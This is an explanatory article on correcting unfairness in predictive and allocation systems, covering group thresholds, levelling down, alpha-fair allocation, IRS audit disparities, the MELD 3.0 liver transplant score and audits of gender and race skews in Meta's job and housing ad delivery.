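Suppose group A makes up 75% of customers and has a median price of $800, while group B makes up 25% and has a median price of $1,200. After the adjustment, the median customer in each group pays 0.75 × 800 + 0.25 × 1,200 = $900, and the insurer's total income stays the same. The adjustment is a form of optimal transport, a family of methods for turning one distribution into another with as little change as possible.

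The drawback is cross-subsidy. If group B really does make more expensive claims, group A now pays for some of them.

A "discrimination-free premium" addresses a narrower problem, the use of other inputs as proxies for group membership. The insurer first trains a model that includes race. It then averages the model's predictions for each customer over the racial mix of all its customers. Suppose the model predicts costs of $1,000 for a Black customer and $800 for a white customer who are otherwise identical, and 20% of all customers are Black. Everyone with those characteristics pays 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 800 = $840.

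If 70% of the people with those characteristics were Black, a model trained without race would predict 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 800 = $940, because its other inputs would act as proxies for race. The discrimination-free premium avoids this proxy effect, and the insurer does not need to know a customer's race when it sets the price.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on long-term care insurance, using survey data on older Americans. The premium depends on several rates, such as the chances of becoming disabled, recovering and dying, so they adjusted each rate separately. Removing race from the model narrowed the gap between Black and white customers' average premiums. The adjustment narrowed it further but did not close it, because the method keeps differences that come from other inputs, such as education and wealth.

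### Thresholds compared with other corrections

Researchers have published hundreds of more elaborate methods that they say improve on group thresholds. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of the comparisons were unfair. The competing methods often started from different models, so a better result could reflect a better model. Researchers also tended to require thresholds to close the gap between groups completely while letting other methods leave some of it open.

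Their solution, called unprocessing, works backwards from a corrected model. It keeps the model's scores but chooses new group thresholds that maximise accuracy and ignore fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are. The rest of the comparison has three steps:

1. Unprocess every model, and pick the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set.
2. Find the best group thresholds for that one model at each tolerance, from no gap at all up to the gap it has without correction.
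3. Compare the results on fresh data with every original model.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models for 11 prediction tasks, using six datasets of between 49,000 and 2.3 million people. They left some models uncorrected and corrected others by changing the data or the training, for example with the reductions method. In every task, adjusting the decision thresholds of the most accurate model gave accuracy at least as high as any other model's at every size of gap between groups, allowing for sampling error.

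The other fairness methods were still useful in some tasks, and produced the most accurate model in three of the five main ones. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time may partly explain this, since training a model with the reductions method took about ten times as long as training the ordinary version.

These results cover only tabular data, not images or text, and only gaps in error rates. They are also of little use to a lender that is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions.

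### When thresholds fail

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested a popular software tool for setting group thresholds in eight evaluations. The data came from seven independent sources, covering criminal justice, incomes, law school admissions (used twice), consumer loans, agricultural loans, health care and education. The tool narrowed the gap in selection rates for 9 of the 14 models whose original gap was above 20 points, but widened it for 3 of the 4 whose original gap was below 5 points.

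Most of the failures had identifiable causes. The gaps below are between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates, in percentage points.

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting (trees that correct earlier trees' errors) | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression, all racial groups | 54.5 | 71.4 |
| The same, only groups with at least 30 people in the test data | 38.5 | 18.7 |
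| School mathematics, random forest, thresholds set on training data | 23.5 | 36.3 |
| The same, thresholds set on held-out data | 23.5 | 0.7 |
| Agricultural loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a few people could determine the whole gap. When groups of fewer than 30 people were left out, the tool narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps. The exception was the random forest, which had almost memorised its training data. Its scores on that data were misleadingly good, and thresholds based on them did not suit new pupils. Developers should therefore set thresholds on data that was not used to train the model, then test them on a third set.

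The evidence about small gaps is weaker because all four models came from two loan datasets. In the agricultural data, the tool also raised the share of businesses predicted to default from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, partly because it set thresholds that weighted accuracy among defaulters and non-defaulters equally, although only 5% of the businesses defaulted. Flagging more businesses made a larger gap between types of business possible.

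*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compares the three families of correction on private synthetic data. Such data consists of artificial records that imitate a real dataset, with enough random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one real person. Organisations use these records to share data, but the noise can worsen disparities. The benchmark used four datasets, three types of model, twelve levels of privacy and eight corrections, with 20 repetitions.

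Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored each result by how close it came to perfect performance with no gap between groups in true positive rates or selection rates. Corrections made after training scored better than corrections to the data in 72.8% of comparisons, and better than corrections made during training in 79.2%. This is likely because corrections made after training adjust the predictions directly, without having to learn a correction from noisy records.

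The average margins were small, at 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale where zero is perfect. The score also weights performance and fairness equally, so an organisation with other priorities might rank the methods differently. Across all eight methods, correction narrowed the gap in true positive rates by an average of 12 points and the gap in selection rates by 9, but widened the gap in accuracy by 2.

### What correction costs

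Rodolfa and colleagues found almost no loss of precision in four programmes with limited places. They had worked with public agencies on three of them:

- mental health outreach to people who had been in jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- housing inspections in San Jose, California
- support for pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador

The fourth used public data from a website where American teachers raise money for their classrooms.

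In the original models, the true positive rate in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group using one period's data, then tested the thresholds on the next period's. The disparities shrank considerably, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every programme.

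They suggest that swapping people across the threshold has little effect on accuracy when a programme can take only the highest-risk people, because those just above and just below the threshold are then nearly all at high risk. They expect larger losses of accuracy where places are plentiful, or where the model predicts much less well for one group.

Accuracy also falls when an organisation tries to satisfy several criteria at once. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, used randomised group thresholds to hold the gaps between groups in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values to about 5 points each. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of an existing method that targets selection rates alone.

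| Data | No correction | Selection rates only | All four measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68% | 67% | 61% |
| US census incomes | 79% | 78% | 69% |

Better thresholds would not have avoided these losses. Even when Jiang and Dobriban chose the thresholds using the test data, which nobody could do in practice, accuracy was only 62% and 69%.

In another test on the census data, they tried to keep gaps between groups to at most 10 points on three measures: true positive rates, positive predictive values and the share of unselected people who have the outcome. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in false positive rates, which they had not constrained, grew from 9 points to 57.

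The type of model can matter as much as the criterion. In one of the law school evaluations in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, adjusting decision thresholds removed at least 96% of the gap for each of three models. Accuracy fell by 16 points for gradient boosting, 15 for logistic regression and 1 for the random forest. Fairness accounts for only part of the loss, because the tool also emphasised balancing the two kinds of error.

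### Levelling down

In the lending example, the coin toss cut the share of reliable white borrowers who got loans from 75% to 60%, but no Black applicant gained a loan. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, meaning that a gap closes because the better-served group gets worse results while the other group gains nothing.

The school district's thresholds are different, because each place taken from group A went to a pupil in group B. With a fixed number of places, one pupil can gain a place only if another loses one. Levelling down is hardest to defend when there is no such limit.

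To illustrate the problem, Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a cancer-screening model that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The figures below are invented.

| Step | White patients' true positive rate | Black patients' true positive rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Flag more borderline Black patients | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
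| Also flag fewer borderline white patients | 80% | 80% | None |

The last step misses ten more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer and finds no additional cancers in Black patients, yet it looks best when judged only by the gap between the two groups.

Software can adjust scores and thresholds automatically. A fairness criterion requires two rates to be equal but does not set their level. The way to equalise them with the least loss of accuracy is usually to change borderline decisions in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's.

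Fairness methods other than threshold adjustment can also lower rates for some or all groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits, one using the reductions method and the other reweighing. Both narrowed the gap between groups partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate for every group.

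To detect levelling down, a validator should report each group's rates before and after the correction, as well as the gap between groups. The report should include selection rates and false positive rates, since a model can reach everyone who needs help by flagging everybody. In the consumer loan data in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, one model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest before correction. Correction reduced the ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from less than 4% overall, although only 20% actually defaulted.

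Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the school district required a true positive rate of at least 80%, it could keep the 60% threshold for group A, lower the threshold for group B to 40%, and reach 92% of future dropouts in A and 80% in B. This would take 110 tutoring places instead of 100, and the district would tutor six more pupils who would have stayed in school anyway. Unnecessary tutoring is a minor harm, but the same kind of error in a fraud investigation is a serious one.

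## Correcting models that allocate scarce resources

Fair scores can still lead to an unfair allocation, because the result also depends on the optimiser's objective and constraints. Suppose a health programme has 100 places. In group A, 150 people need a place and would each gain 5 units of health from it. In group B, 100 people need one and would each gain 4.

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Total gain | Loss |
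|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | 100 | 0 | 500 | None |
| Equal coverage (the same share of each group) | 60 | 40 | 460 | 8% |
| Equal average gain per person in need | 55 | 45 | 455 | 9% |

Under the first rule, a one-unit difference in predicted gain leaves group B with no places. If the prediction for B rose from 4.9 to 5.1, all 100 places would move from A to B.

Now suppose the model has underestimated the gain for B, which is really 6 units per person. The best allocation would give B every place, for a total of 600. The first rule achieves 500, the lowest possible total if every place is filled. Equal coverage achieves 540, and the third rule achieves 545 despite using the wrong estimate. Spreading the places between groups therefore also limits the damage from a bad prediction.

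The all-or-nothing pattern persists within each group under a fairness constraint. When Osei's optimiser must equalise two groups' average predicted benefits, at most one person in each group gets a partial share, and everyone else gets a full share or nothing. The constraint changes how much each group receives, but the optimiser still funds people within each group in order of predicted benefit.

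### Where bias enters an allocation

| Entry point | How it could happen in the example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The programme counts only the total gain | Recompute the allocation under other objectives |
| Benefit estimates | The model predicts a gain of 4 for B when the truth is 6 | Vary the estimates within their margin of error |
| Constraints | 80 places must go to a clinic that mainly serves A | Relax each constraint and see who gains |
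| Who is counted | Only 50 of the 100 people in B have registered | Compare the list of candidates with the population in need |

The last problem is easy to miss because the allocation can look fair. With 150 people registered from A and 50 from B, equal coverage gives A 75 places and B 25. This covers half of the registered people in each group, but B's 25 places cover only a quarter of the people in B who need one.

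A constraint binds if relaxing it would improve the best solution. The improvement from relaxing it by one unit is its shadow price, which most optimisation software reports. If the programme must reserve 40 places for B, the shadow price is 1, because moving one place to A would replace a gain of 4 with a gain of 5. An auditor should look for binding constraints that nobody chose with fairness in mind, such as staffing levels or a clinic's location.

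### Fairness objectives and quotas

Many fairness objectives belong to one family, alpha-fairness, which Wang and Chen use in their allocation models. If uᵢ is person i's benefit, the optimiser maximises

Σ uᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1

The number α sets how much extra weight goes to people who would otherwise get little. At α = 0, the formula is the total benefit. At α = 1, it gives proportional fairness, which means no change could raise some people's benefits by a larger total percentage than it lowers others'. As α grows without limit, the result approaches max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off person's benefit as large as possible.

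In the example, let gᵢ be person i's gain from a full place. If places were divisible and α were above zero, person i's best share would be proportional to gᵢ^((1 − α)/α).

| α | Places for A | Places for B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (largest total) | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 35 | 465 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 60 | 40 | 460 |
| 2 | 57 | 43 | 457 |
| Very large (max-min fairness) | 55 | 45 | 455 |

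Proportional fairness here gives equal coverage, and max-min fairness gives equal average gain. Most of the change happens between α = 0 and α = 0.5, so even a mild preference for equality prevents the extreme result.

The choice of 1 rather than 2 for α is hard to explain to the public. A group quota, which reserves a number of places for each group, is easier to understand. It also does not depend on how the groups' predicted gains compare, so B would keep its 40 places whether its members gained 4 units or 6. The programme can still use predictions to rank people within each group. However, a fixed quota becomes outdated if the groups' needs change, and in the United States a quota by race or sex raises the same legal problems as separate thresholds.

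### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the total benefit that a fair rule gives up:

(largest possible total − total under the fair rule) / largest possible total

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis coined the term in 2011 and proved limits on how high the price can be. For n people who could each gain the same maximum benefit, the price is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness

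1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness

| Number of people | Limit for proportional fairness | Limit for max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao and Ding, 2023) tightens the limit for proportional fairness and extends the analysis of both rules to people whose maximum benefits differ. With many such people, the worst case is less severe than the earlier work implied.

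These limits are a poor guide to a typical case. Fairness greatly reduces the total benefit when helping one person uses resources that could have helped many others, as when one patient's treatment costs as much as fifty other patients' treatments. In the example, 250 people compete for places, but max-min fairness reduces the total benefit by only 9% because everyone needs one place and would benefit by a similar amount.

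Equal coverage appears to reduce the total gain by 8%, but this figure also depends on the predictions. If B's true gain were 6, switching from the first rule to equal coverage would instead raise the total by 8%, from 500 to 540.

### When a lottery is better

Most places cannot be divided, so a share of 0.4 has to mean a 40% chance of getting one. A lottery among all 250 people gives each person that chance. On average, the lottery produces the same 60–40 split and 460 units as equal coverage, and the programme does not need to know anyone's group or predicted gain. In a single draw, B would usually get between 33 and 47 places.

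A lottery is a good choice when people's predicted gains differ by less than the margin of error. If B's predicted gain were 4.8, give or take 0.5, a lottery would reduce the total gain by less than 2%, while preferring A would exclude B because of a difference that may not exist. Comparing the lottery's winners with its losers also shows how much each group actually gains.

A lottery is a bad choice when some people would clearly gain far more than others, or would die without help. A programme can instead admit those people first and draw lots among the candidates near the cut-off. It can also weight the lottery. Giving members of group A a 36% chance and members of group B a 45% chance would equalise their expected gains.

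### Tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a limited number of auditors, so it uses predictive models to help choose which tax returns to check. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. They used one estimator that should understate the racial gap and another that should overstate it, and checked both assumptions against self-reported race data from North Carolina.

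The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, depending on the estimate. In the lower estimate, the rates were 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audits these claimants more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in the main analysis. The larger part arose because the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. It also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

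The researchers then recomputed the allocation of audits under other objectives. They used data from audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, in which IRS staff check nearly every line of the return. These audits showed how much each person had underreported, including people whom the IRS's models would not have selected. The researchers ranked the EITC claimants in several ways and, for each ranking, selected the top 1.45%, matching the actual audit rate for claimants.

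| Returns ranked by | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Predicting total underreported tax instead of overclaimed credits reversed the gap and found more unpaid tax. The first row is close to the real audit rates. Government documents also describe the main program for selecting EITC audits as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for credits.

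The two objectives lead auditors to different mistakes. In the random audits, 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had wrongly claimed a dependant, such as a child who did not meet the rules. These mistakes lead to large overclaims of credits. But the largest sums of unpaid tax came from business owners who hid so much income that they appeared to qualify for the EITC, and these owners were disproportionately not Black.

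Prediction errors widened the gap. Selecting people by their actual overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.1 percentage points, but selecting them by predicted overclaims produced a gap of 1.8. This may be because the IRS checks claims against birth records, which more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

Staffing limits how easily the objective can be changed. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Under the new objective, the share of EITC audits that involve such business returns would rise from 3% to 93%, and the total cost would rise nearly tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax found would far exceed this cost, but the IRS might have to do fewer audits until it could train more staff. When they held the share of business returns fixed, the new objective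 selected more Black taxpayers than it did without this limit, though still fewer than the credit-based objective did.

In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings. It promised substantially fewer postal audits focused on the EITC and similar credits, and said it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. A letter published by the Treasury Department (2024) describes another constraint that contributed to the gap. The IRS had been taking a fixed number of cases from some streams of work, even though late filers differ from early filers. It now picks the most productive cases as the mix changes.

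The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned pilots of two others. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's tax watchdog, found that the IRS had no results yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, had warned that the label had a different problem, because planning from past audits could steer the IRS towards people who do not answer its letters instead of people with confirmed errors.

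The shift to business returns has probably become harder since then. According to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year as the IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff.

### Liver transplants

American hospitals offer donated livers to the sickest patients first. Since 2002 they have measured urgency with the Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD), which uses laboratory tests to predict whether a patient will survive the next three months. A higher score moves a patient up the waiting list.

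One of the tests measures creatinine, the waste product also used in the kidney function equation. Women have less muscle on average, so they produce less creatinine, which makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. According to *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities*, this is considered the main reason for the disparity between the sexes. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites studies in which women had 30% higher odds of death than men. Women's transplant rates were 9% lower than men's before MELD was introduced and 14% lower afterwards.

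In July 2023 the United States adopted a revised score, MELD 3.0. It gives every woman 1.33 extra points, adds a test for the protein albumin and caps creatinine at 3.0 mg/dL. In a simulation before the change, the new score reduced deaths on the waiting list from 7,850 to 7,788 and moved 15% of women into a higher category.

A score that includes sex also needs a rule for recording sex. In *Reply*, Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) explain that the transplant network now records birth sex separately from "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation".

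*Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,463 patients who joined the list before the change with 15,619 who joined after it. The table shows the paper's estimates of the chance of surviving 180 days on the list.

| | Before MELD 3.0 | After MELD 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| Men | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| Gap | 0.95 points | 0.51 points |

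The figures from Di Napoli and colleagues do not clearly support their conclusion that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap between women and men. The gap narrowed by 0.4 points, but their standard errors imply a margin of error of about 1.5 points on that change, so the true gap could have closed, stayed the same or grown. The measured gap narrowed because survival fell more for men than for women, not because women's survival improved.

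The comparison has other weaknesses. The paper describes the two periods as equally long, but its dates give 324 days before the change and 417 after it. The paper also stops following patients when they leave the list, so its survival figures do not show whether women now get more transplants, which was the purpose of the extra points.

Even a perfect estimate of urgency might not give women equal access to transplants. A small woman often cannot receive a liver from a larger donor, whatever her score. Men also qualify more often for extra points under special rules for conditions such as liver cancer. MELD 3.0 gives women of every height the same 1.33 points, although Di Napoli and colleagues cite evidence of higher mortality among women shorter than 166 cm. They also cite a finding that giving the shortest 8% of women one or two more points would reduce deaths on the waiting list.

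### Training predictions and allocations together

Researchers have begun to train predictors on the quality of the resulting allocation, and not only on accuracy. Wang and Chen's method repeats four steps:

1. Predict each person's benefit.
2. Calculate the alpha-fair allocation from those predictions.
3. Use people's true benefits to calculate the regret, meaning how far this allocation's fairness score falls below the best possible score.
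4. Adjust the predictor to reduce the combined penalty below.

μ × prediction error + λ × difference in error between groups + regret

The weights μ and λ set the importance of the first two terms. The fourth step works because alpha-fair allocations, unlike all-or-nothing ones, change gradually as the predictions change.

Wang and Chen tested the method on 48,784 patients from Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital data. They used chronic conditions and avoidable costs to construct each patient's "true" benefit, and set α to 2. Lower figures are better in every column.

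| What the predictor was trained to reduce | Regret, simple linear model | Regret, larger neural network | Difference in error between racial groups, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.193 | 0.139 | 21.2 |
| Regret only | 0.229 | 0.129 | 71.0 |
| All three terms | 0.131 | 0.130 | 25.3 |

Training on all three terms helped the simple model most. The larger network already predicted well enough to produce a good allocation, so there was less to gain. Training on regret alone more than tripled the difference in error between racial groups. At α = 0.5 and α = 1.5, the advantage in regret disappeared.

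The evidence on race is limited. When α is 2, Wang and Chen's group-based measure of fairness is identical to the ordinary measure for individuals, so the regret figures in the table measure how fairly the model treated patients in general and give no separate weight to equality between Black patients and others.

Their method extends a 2025 method by Jeon and colleagues, which trained for accuracy and decision quality but not for equal accuracy between groups. Osei discusses another 2025 proposal, by De Vos and colleagues, to measure fairness only in the range of scores where decisions change. For a programme with 100 places, that would mean measuring fairness among the candidates ranked near 100th.

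## Correcting advertising and ranking systems

Advertising space is also scarce, and platforms such as Facebook allocate it by auction each time a user's screen has room for an advertisement. An employer can aim a job advertisement at everyone and still reach mostly men, because the platform decides who sees it.

### How an auction skews an audience

The advertisement with the highest total value wins the auction. For Facebook's owner, Meta, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

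total value = bid × predicted chance that the user responds + quality score

A response may be a click or a job application, depending on the advertiser's objective. Meta's software usually sets the bid within the advertiser's budget. In this invented example, a job advertisement has a quality score of 0.02.

| User | Bid | Predicted chance of a click | Total value | Best rival's total value | Sees the job? |
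|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | $5 | 2.0% | 0.12 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Woman, less likely to click | $5 | 1.6% | 0.10 | 0.11 | No |
| Woman, equally likely to click | $5 | 2.0% | 0.12 | 0.13 | No |

A woman may not see a job ad because the platform predicts that she is less interested in it, or because a shop will pay more than the employer to reach women. Either effect, repeated over thousands of auctions, can produce a mostly male audience for the ad.

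### What the audits could prove

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) studied a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and engineering that ran in 191 countries and targeted adults of both sexes. Facebook showed it 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. Women clicked on it 0.167% of the times they were shown it and men 0.131%, so lack of interest does not explain the gap. The gap was also no larger in countries where fewer women worked or went to school.

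The remaining explanation was price. Facebook recommended higher bids for reaching women, probably because women make more household purchases and shops compete for their attention. With the same maximum bid for everyone, the careers advertisement would lose more of the auctions for women. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers could not see the auctions. Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) quotes costs of $1.74 to reach a woman on Instagram and 95 cents to reach a man. In the same figures, Twitter showed the advertisement more often to women, although Lambrecht and Tucker report that men saw it more on every platform.

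*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested the price explanation by running one Facebook advertisement on budgets of $1 to $50 a day. The audience was more than 55% male on very low budgets and less than 45% male on high ones.

They then kept the budget, target audience and timing the same and changed only the content. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Facebook does not report race, so the researchers targeted white voters in some parts of North Carolina and Black voters in others, then inferred race from location. Rival bids could not explain the differences, because all the advertisements competed for the same people at the same time.

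Users' reactions could not fully explain the differences in who saw the ads either. The researchers made the ads' pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the ads were aimed at all US users, men still made up 58% of the audience for those with stereotypically masculine pictures, compared with 44% for those with feminine ones. Facebook's software was apparently classifying the pictures itself.

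A platform could still argue that more men are qualified for lumber work. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) ruled out this defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by pairing ads for jobs that require similar qualifications at employers whose workforces have different gender balances.

| Job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women |
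|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | A car dealer (18% in the industry) | A jeweller (62% in the industry) |

The two advertisements in each pair ran at the same time to the same audience, and each pair was tested on three audiences. On Facebook, the advertisement for the employer with more women reached a significantly larger share of women in all nine tests. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine gaps was significant, and barely so, which is weak evidence of a skew given the number of tests.

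These advertisements used the "conversions" objective, which targets people likely to apply. When the researchers instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three tests for each job, so the advertiser's objective cannot account for the whole skew. The groups may still have differed in their interest in the two employers, but that would not mean they differed in qualifications.

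### The Dutch and French rulings

The campaign group Global Witness ran tests in six countries, including France, the Netherlands and India. According to KVIA, Facebook showed advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. Complaints based on this work led to two official findings against Meta in 2025.

In February, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had the burden of proving that its algorithm did not discriminate by gender and had failed to do so. It told Meta to revise the algorithm.

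On 10 October, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, found that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements treats users differently because of their gender. It classed this as indirect sex discrimination (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Global Witness had brought the case with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). The watchdog gave Meta three months to outline corrective measures (Kumararajah, *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*). Meta rejected the ruling.

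### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms for delivering housing advertisements relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta settled, paid the legal maximum penalty of $115,054, and agreed to build a system to correct the problem, which it calls the Variance Reduction System. It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

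The system compares two sets of shares. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the advertisements, from any advertiser, that the targeted users saw in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular advertisement. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
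|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 15% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 25% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| Difference | 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

In this hypothetical example, the variance is 20%/2 = 10%, so a tenth of the views would have to move between groups to match the eligible ratios.

While an advertisement is running, the system repeatedly measures the variance and applies a multiplier to raise or lower the bid for particular users. In the auction example, raising the bid for the first woman by 15% gives a total value of $5.75 × 0.016 + 0.02 = 0.112, enough to win. The component that decides whether to raise or lower the bid receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not her gender or race. The summary must contain some information about group membership, or the adjustments could not close the gap.

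The settlement sets targets for the share of housing advertisements whose variance stays within 5% or 10%. Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports results for advertisements with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024.

| Variance | Required share of advertisements | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
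| Race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and ran no test advertisements of its own. Meta infers race from surname and postcode, using a 50% cut-off. Using artificial data, Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to this cut-off.

Imana and colleagues tested the system independently in 2025. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, labelling one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. The products included hair care, golf and education, because Meta may reject real housing advertisements that lack the label. The racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 tests without the system, but with it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. These figures may overstate how well the system works, because the researchers had to estimate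 the eligible ratios from the average results of advertisements that used it.

On average, the corrected advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests with the hair product, both of the groups compared saw less of the advertisement, which is a clear case of levelling down.

The version that Meta applied voluntarily to job and credit advertisements appeared much weaker. The audience for the hair advertisement was 60–65% Black without the system, 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, and 43–44% Black when it was labelled as housing. This comparison used only one advertisement, but it suggests that Meta applied looser limits where no court order required tighter ones.

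Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement's targets:

- They count views instead of people. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance by gender.
- They count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. Meta could meet the 81% target for race while exempting the largest 19% of advertisements. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. The researchers do not show that Meta does this.

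Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes the system as operating, but it is unclear whether Meta has kept it running without supervision. The Justice Department's page on the case was last updated in January 2025, and the latest compliance report it lists is from October 2024, which Guidehouse revised that December.

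### Splitting the budget

A simpler correction is to run a separate campaign for each group. Imana and colleagues ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the results with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. The separate campaigns nearly always reached more people in every group.

American advertisers usually cannot run separate campaigns for different demographic groups when advertising jobs, housing or credit, because platforms prohibit targeting by gender or race in those areas. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate careers campaigns for men and women, the platform refused. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets between groups on advertisers' behalf.

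Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting with a state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and advertisers cannot target the unknown group alone. Leaving this group out would exclude people with little online history, who are more likely to be poor, and people with non-binary identities. The researchers therefore alternated between two pairs of campaigns, splitting the budget equally within each pair. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men and unknown users. In the second, one targeted men and the other targeted women and unknown users.

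| Men's share of views among users labelled male or female | Original campaign | Campaigns including unknown users | Campaigns for one gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim: most clicks | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Aim: most use of the website | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

Corpus and Koenecke conclude that including unknown users reduced the skew, but both changes in that column are smaller than their margins of error. The new campaigns also ran for six weeks in winter, while the originals ran for 31 weeks from April to November, so the season may have affected the comparison.

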